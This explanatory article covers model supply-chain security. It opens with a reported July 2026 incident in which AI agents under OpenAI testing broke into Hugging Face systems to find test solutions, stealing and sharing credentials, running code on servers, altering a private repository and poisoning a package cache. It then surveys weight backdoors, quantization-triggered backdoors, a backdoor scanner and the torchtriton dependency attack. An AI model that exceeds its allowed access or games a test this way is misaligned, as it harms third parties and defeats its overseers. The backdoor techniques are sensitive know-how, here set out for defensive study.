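In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents were looking for the solutions to the test, ExploitGym, and had guessed that Hugging Face might store them.

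The agents do not appear to have altered any public model. Hugging Face reported on July 16 that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that users host on the site. It also checked its published packages, which presumably include `huggingface_hub` and Transformers, and found them clean.

That first statement came out only three days after the attack ended, but later reports agree with it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hugging Face's technical report says that the only customer files the agents accessed were test solutions in five datasets. OpenAI's technical report lists many unauthorised actions, including the agents' creation of new repositories and datasets, but no change to anyone's published model.

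The agents' aim probably explains this better than any barrier does. They wanted answers, and changing a model would not have helped them. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira, who noticed that the agent had only simulated its destructive commands to the cloud service.

An attacker with other aims could have done serious harm with the same access. The agents found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the credentials allowed changes on Hugging Face, and shared them with one another. They also ran code on 41 servers that process datasets and obtained credentials for production systems. OpenAI does not say which models the 14 accounts could change, or whether the agents could have overwritten stored models through their access to Hugging Face's servers.

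Which client checks would have revealed an altered model depends on how the attacker changed it:

- If the attacker had used one of the stolen credentials to upload new weights, the hub would have recorded an ordinary commit with correct hashes. The size check and `hf cache verify` would both have passed. Users with an earlier pinned commit would have kept the original weights, and the publisher's signature, if there was one, would not have matched the new ones.
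- If the attacker had changed a stored file but not the hub's records, `hf cache verify` would have reported a wrong hash.
- If the attacker had changed both the file and the records, users would have needed a signature or a hash from outside the hub. A Git clone at a commit hash they had saved earlier would also have failed.

By default, `huggingface_hub` would have delivered an altered model in all three cases, provided the model was the right size. Most users would have had to wait for Hugging Face to discover the change. People who had downloaded IBM's signed Granite models that week could verify them without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

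### Backdoors in the weights

*BadNets* (Gu et al., 2017) demonstrated a backdoor in a network that recognised American traffic signs. The network read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed-limit sign. The backdoor survived when the researchers retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, and the sticker still reduced its accuracy by 25 per cent on average.

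In 2023, the French company Mithril Security applied the idea to language models on Hugging Face in *PoisonGPT*. It edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It then uploaded the edited model under an account name that left out one letter of "EleutherAI". On a standard benchmark, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. Unlike a classic backdoor, the edit needed no secret trigger, but a user would notice the false answer only by asking about that subject.

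A check of the maker's name or signature could have exposed the copy. A check of the weights themselves would not, because the edited file has the same format, tensor shapes and length as the original, and its numbers look just as ordinary. The editing method can also correct a mistake in a model, and the resulting file doesn't show whether the new fact is true. To judge that, someone has to run the model and know the right answer.

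Trying every possible trigger is not practical either. If a tokenizer has 50,000 entries and the trigger is three tokens long, there are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible triggers. At a thousand tests a second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years, and the tester would still have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared.

Testing a model also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can add a backdoor that no efficient test can find from the model's inputs and outputs alone. The proof does not rule out finding a backdoor by examining the weights, and real attackers may use cruder methods.

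Some detection methods look inside the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner for backdoored language models. These models tend to memorise the examples an attacker trained them on, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce some of its training text, then searches that text for phrases that cause unusual patterns in the model's attention and outputs. It works even when the trigger is not known in advance, which makes it much more useful than a list of known attacks. But it depends on the model having memorised the examples, and it has to run the model many times. A hub could do this once for each model more easily than a client library could before every load.

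Even careful testing can miss an attack if the tested version of a model isn't the one people run. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes weights that seem harmless at full precision but become malicious when someone quantizes them to GGUF. Quantization rounds many slightly different numbers to the same value, so 0.21 and 0.24 might both become 0.2. An attacker can therefore adjust the original weights to hide the bad behaviour, as long as the adjusted weights still round to the malicious version.

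The attack worked on three language models and nine GGUF quantization types. The quantized models differed from the full-precision ones by 88.7 percentage points in tests for insecure code, 85.0 points in tests for inserting chosen content, and 30.1 points in tests for refusing harmless requests. These figures come from laboratory tests and do not measure how often the attack occurs on hubs.

This also limits what users can learn by repeating a conversion, as Liu and Tsai tried to do, because in this attack a conversion that nobody has tampered with activates the backdoor. Users have to test the quantized file they will run.

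### When the library itself is malicious

An attacker who controls the client library can remove its checks or make them always succeed. The library also runs with the user's permissions, so the attacker can steal files and passwords without waiting for the user to load a model. The same applies to every package the library depends on, because Python gives them all the same access.

This happened to PyTorch's users in December 2022, as PyTorch explained on its website. Its nightly builds, test versions it releases every day, needed a package called `torchtriton` from PyTorch's own server. An attacker uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. When users installed a nightly build with pip, Python's standard installer, pip downloaded the attacker's package instead.

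The package contained a program that collected environment variables, SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and up to a thousand files from the user's home folder, and sent them to the attacker. The environment variables could include a Hugging Face token. The program ran when other code imported the package, and PyTorch did not import it by default. The attack affected Linux users who had installed a nightly build with pip between December 25 and 30, but not users of the stable version.

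Checks on models would not have stopped this attack, because it did not involve a model. PyTorch fixed the problem by renaming the dependency and registering the new name on PyPI before anybody else could. The attack exploited the same weakness as a reused model name on Hugging Face, since in both cases software requests a name and accepts whatever is published under it.

pip does have a check that would have stopped it. In its hash-checking mode, which is off by default, the user supplies a list with the expected hash of every package, and pip refuses a file that does not match. A list from before December 25 would have excluded the attacker's package. It does not help if the developers themselves release a malicious version and the user records its hash.

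The agents in the July 2026 breach also reached software that other programs rely on. They modified one of Hugging Face's private source code repositories, which OpenAI does not name, and opened a draft request to merge the change. According to OpenAI, nobody merged it and none of it reached a release.

They also got a package cache inside OpenAI's network to store their container image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any system had run it. Many companies use such a cache to control which packages and models their staff can install, so one altered entry could reach every machine that requests the trusted name. A machine that requests a container image by its hash would have rejected the replacement.

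A malicious package can defeat a separate verification program, such as model-signing, running on the same machine by altering that program or by changing the model after verification. Verifying the model on another machine keeps the package from altering the verification program, but a compromised library can still alter the weights in memory as it loads them.
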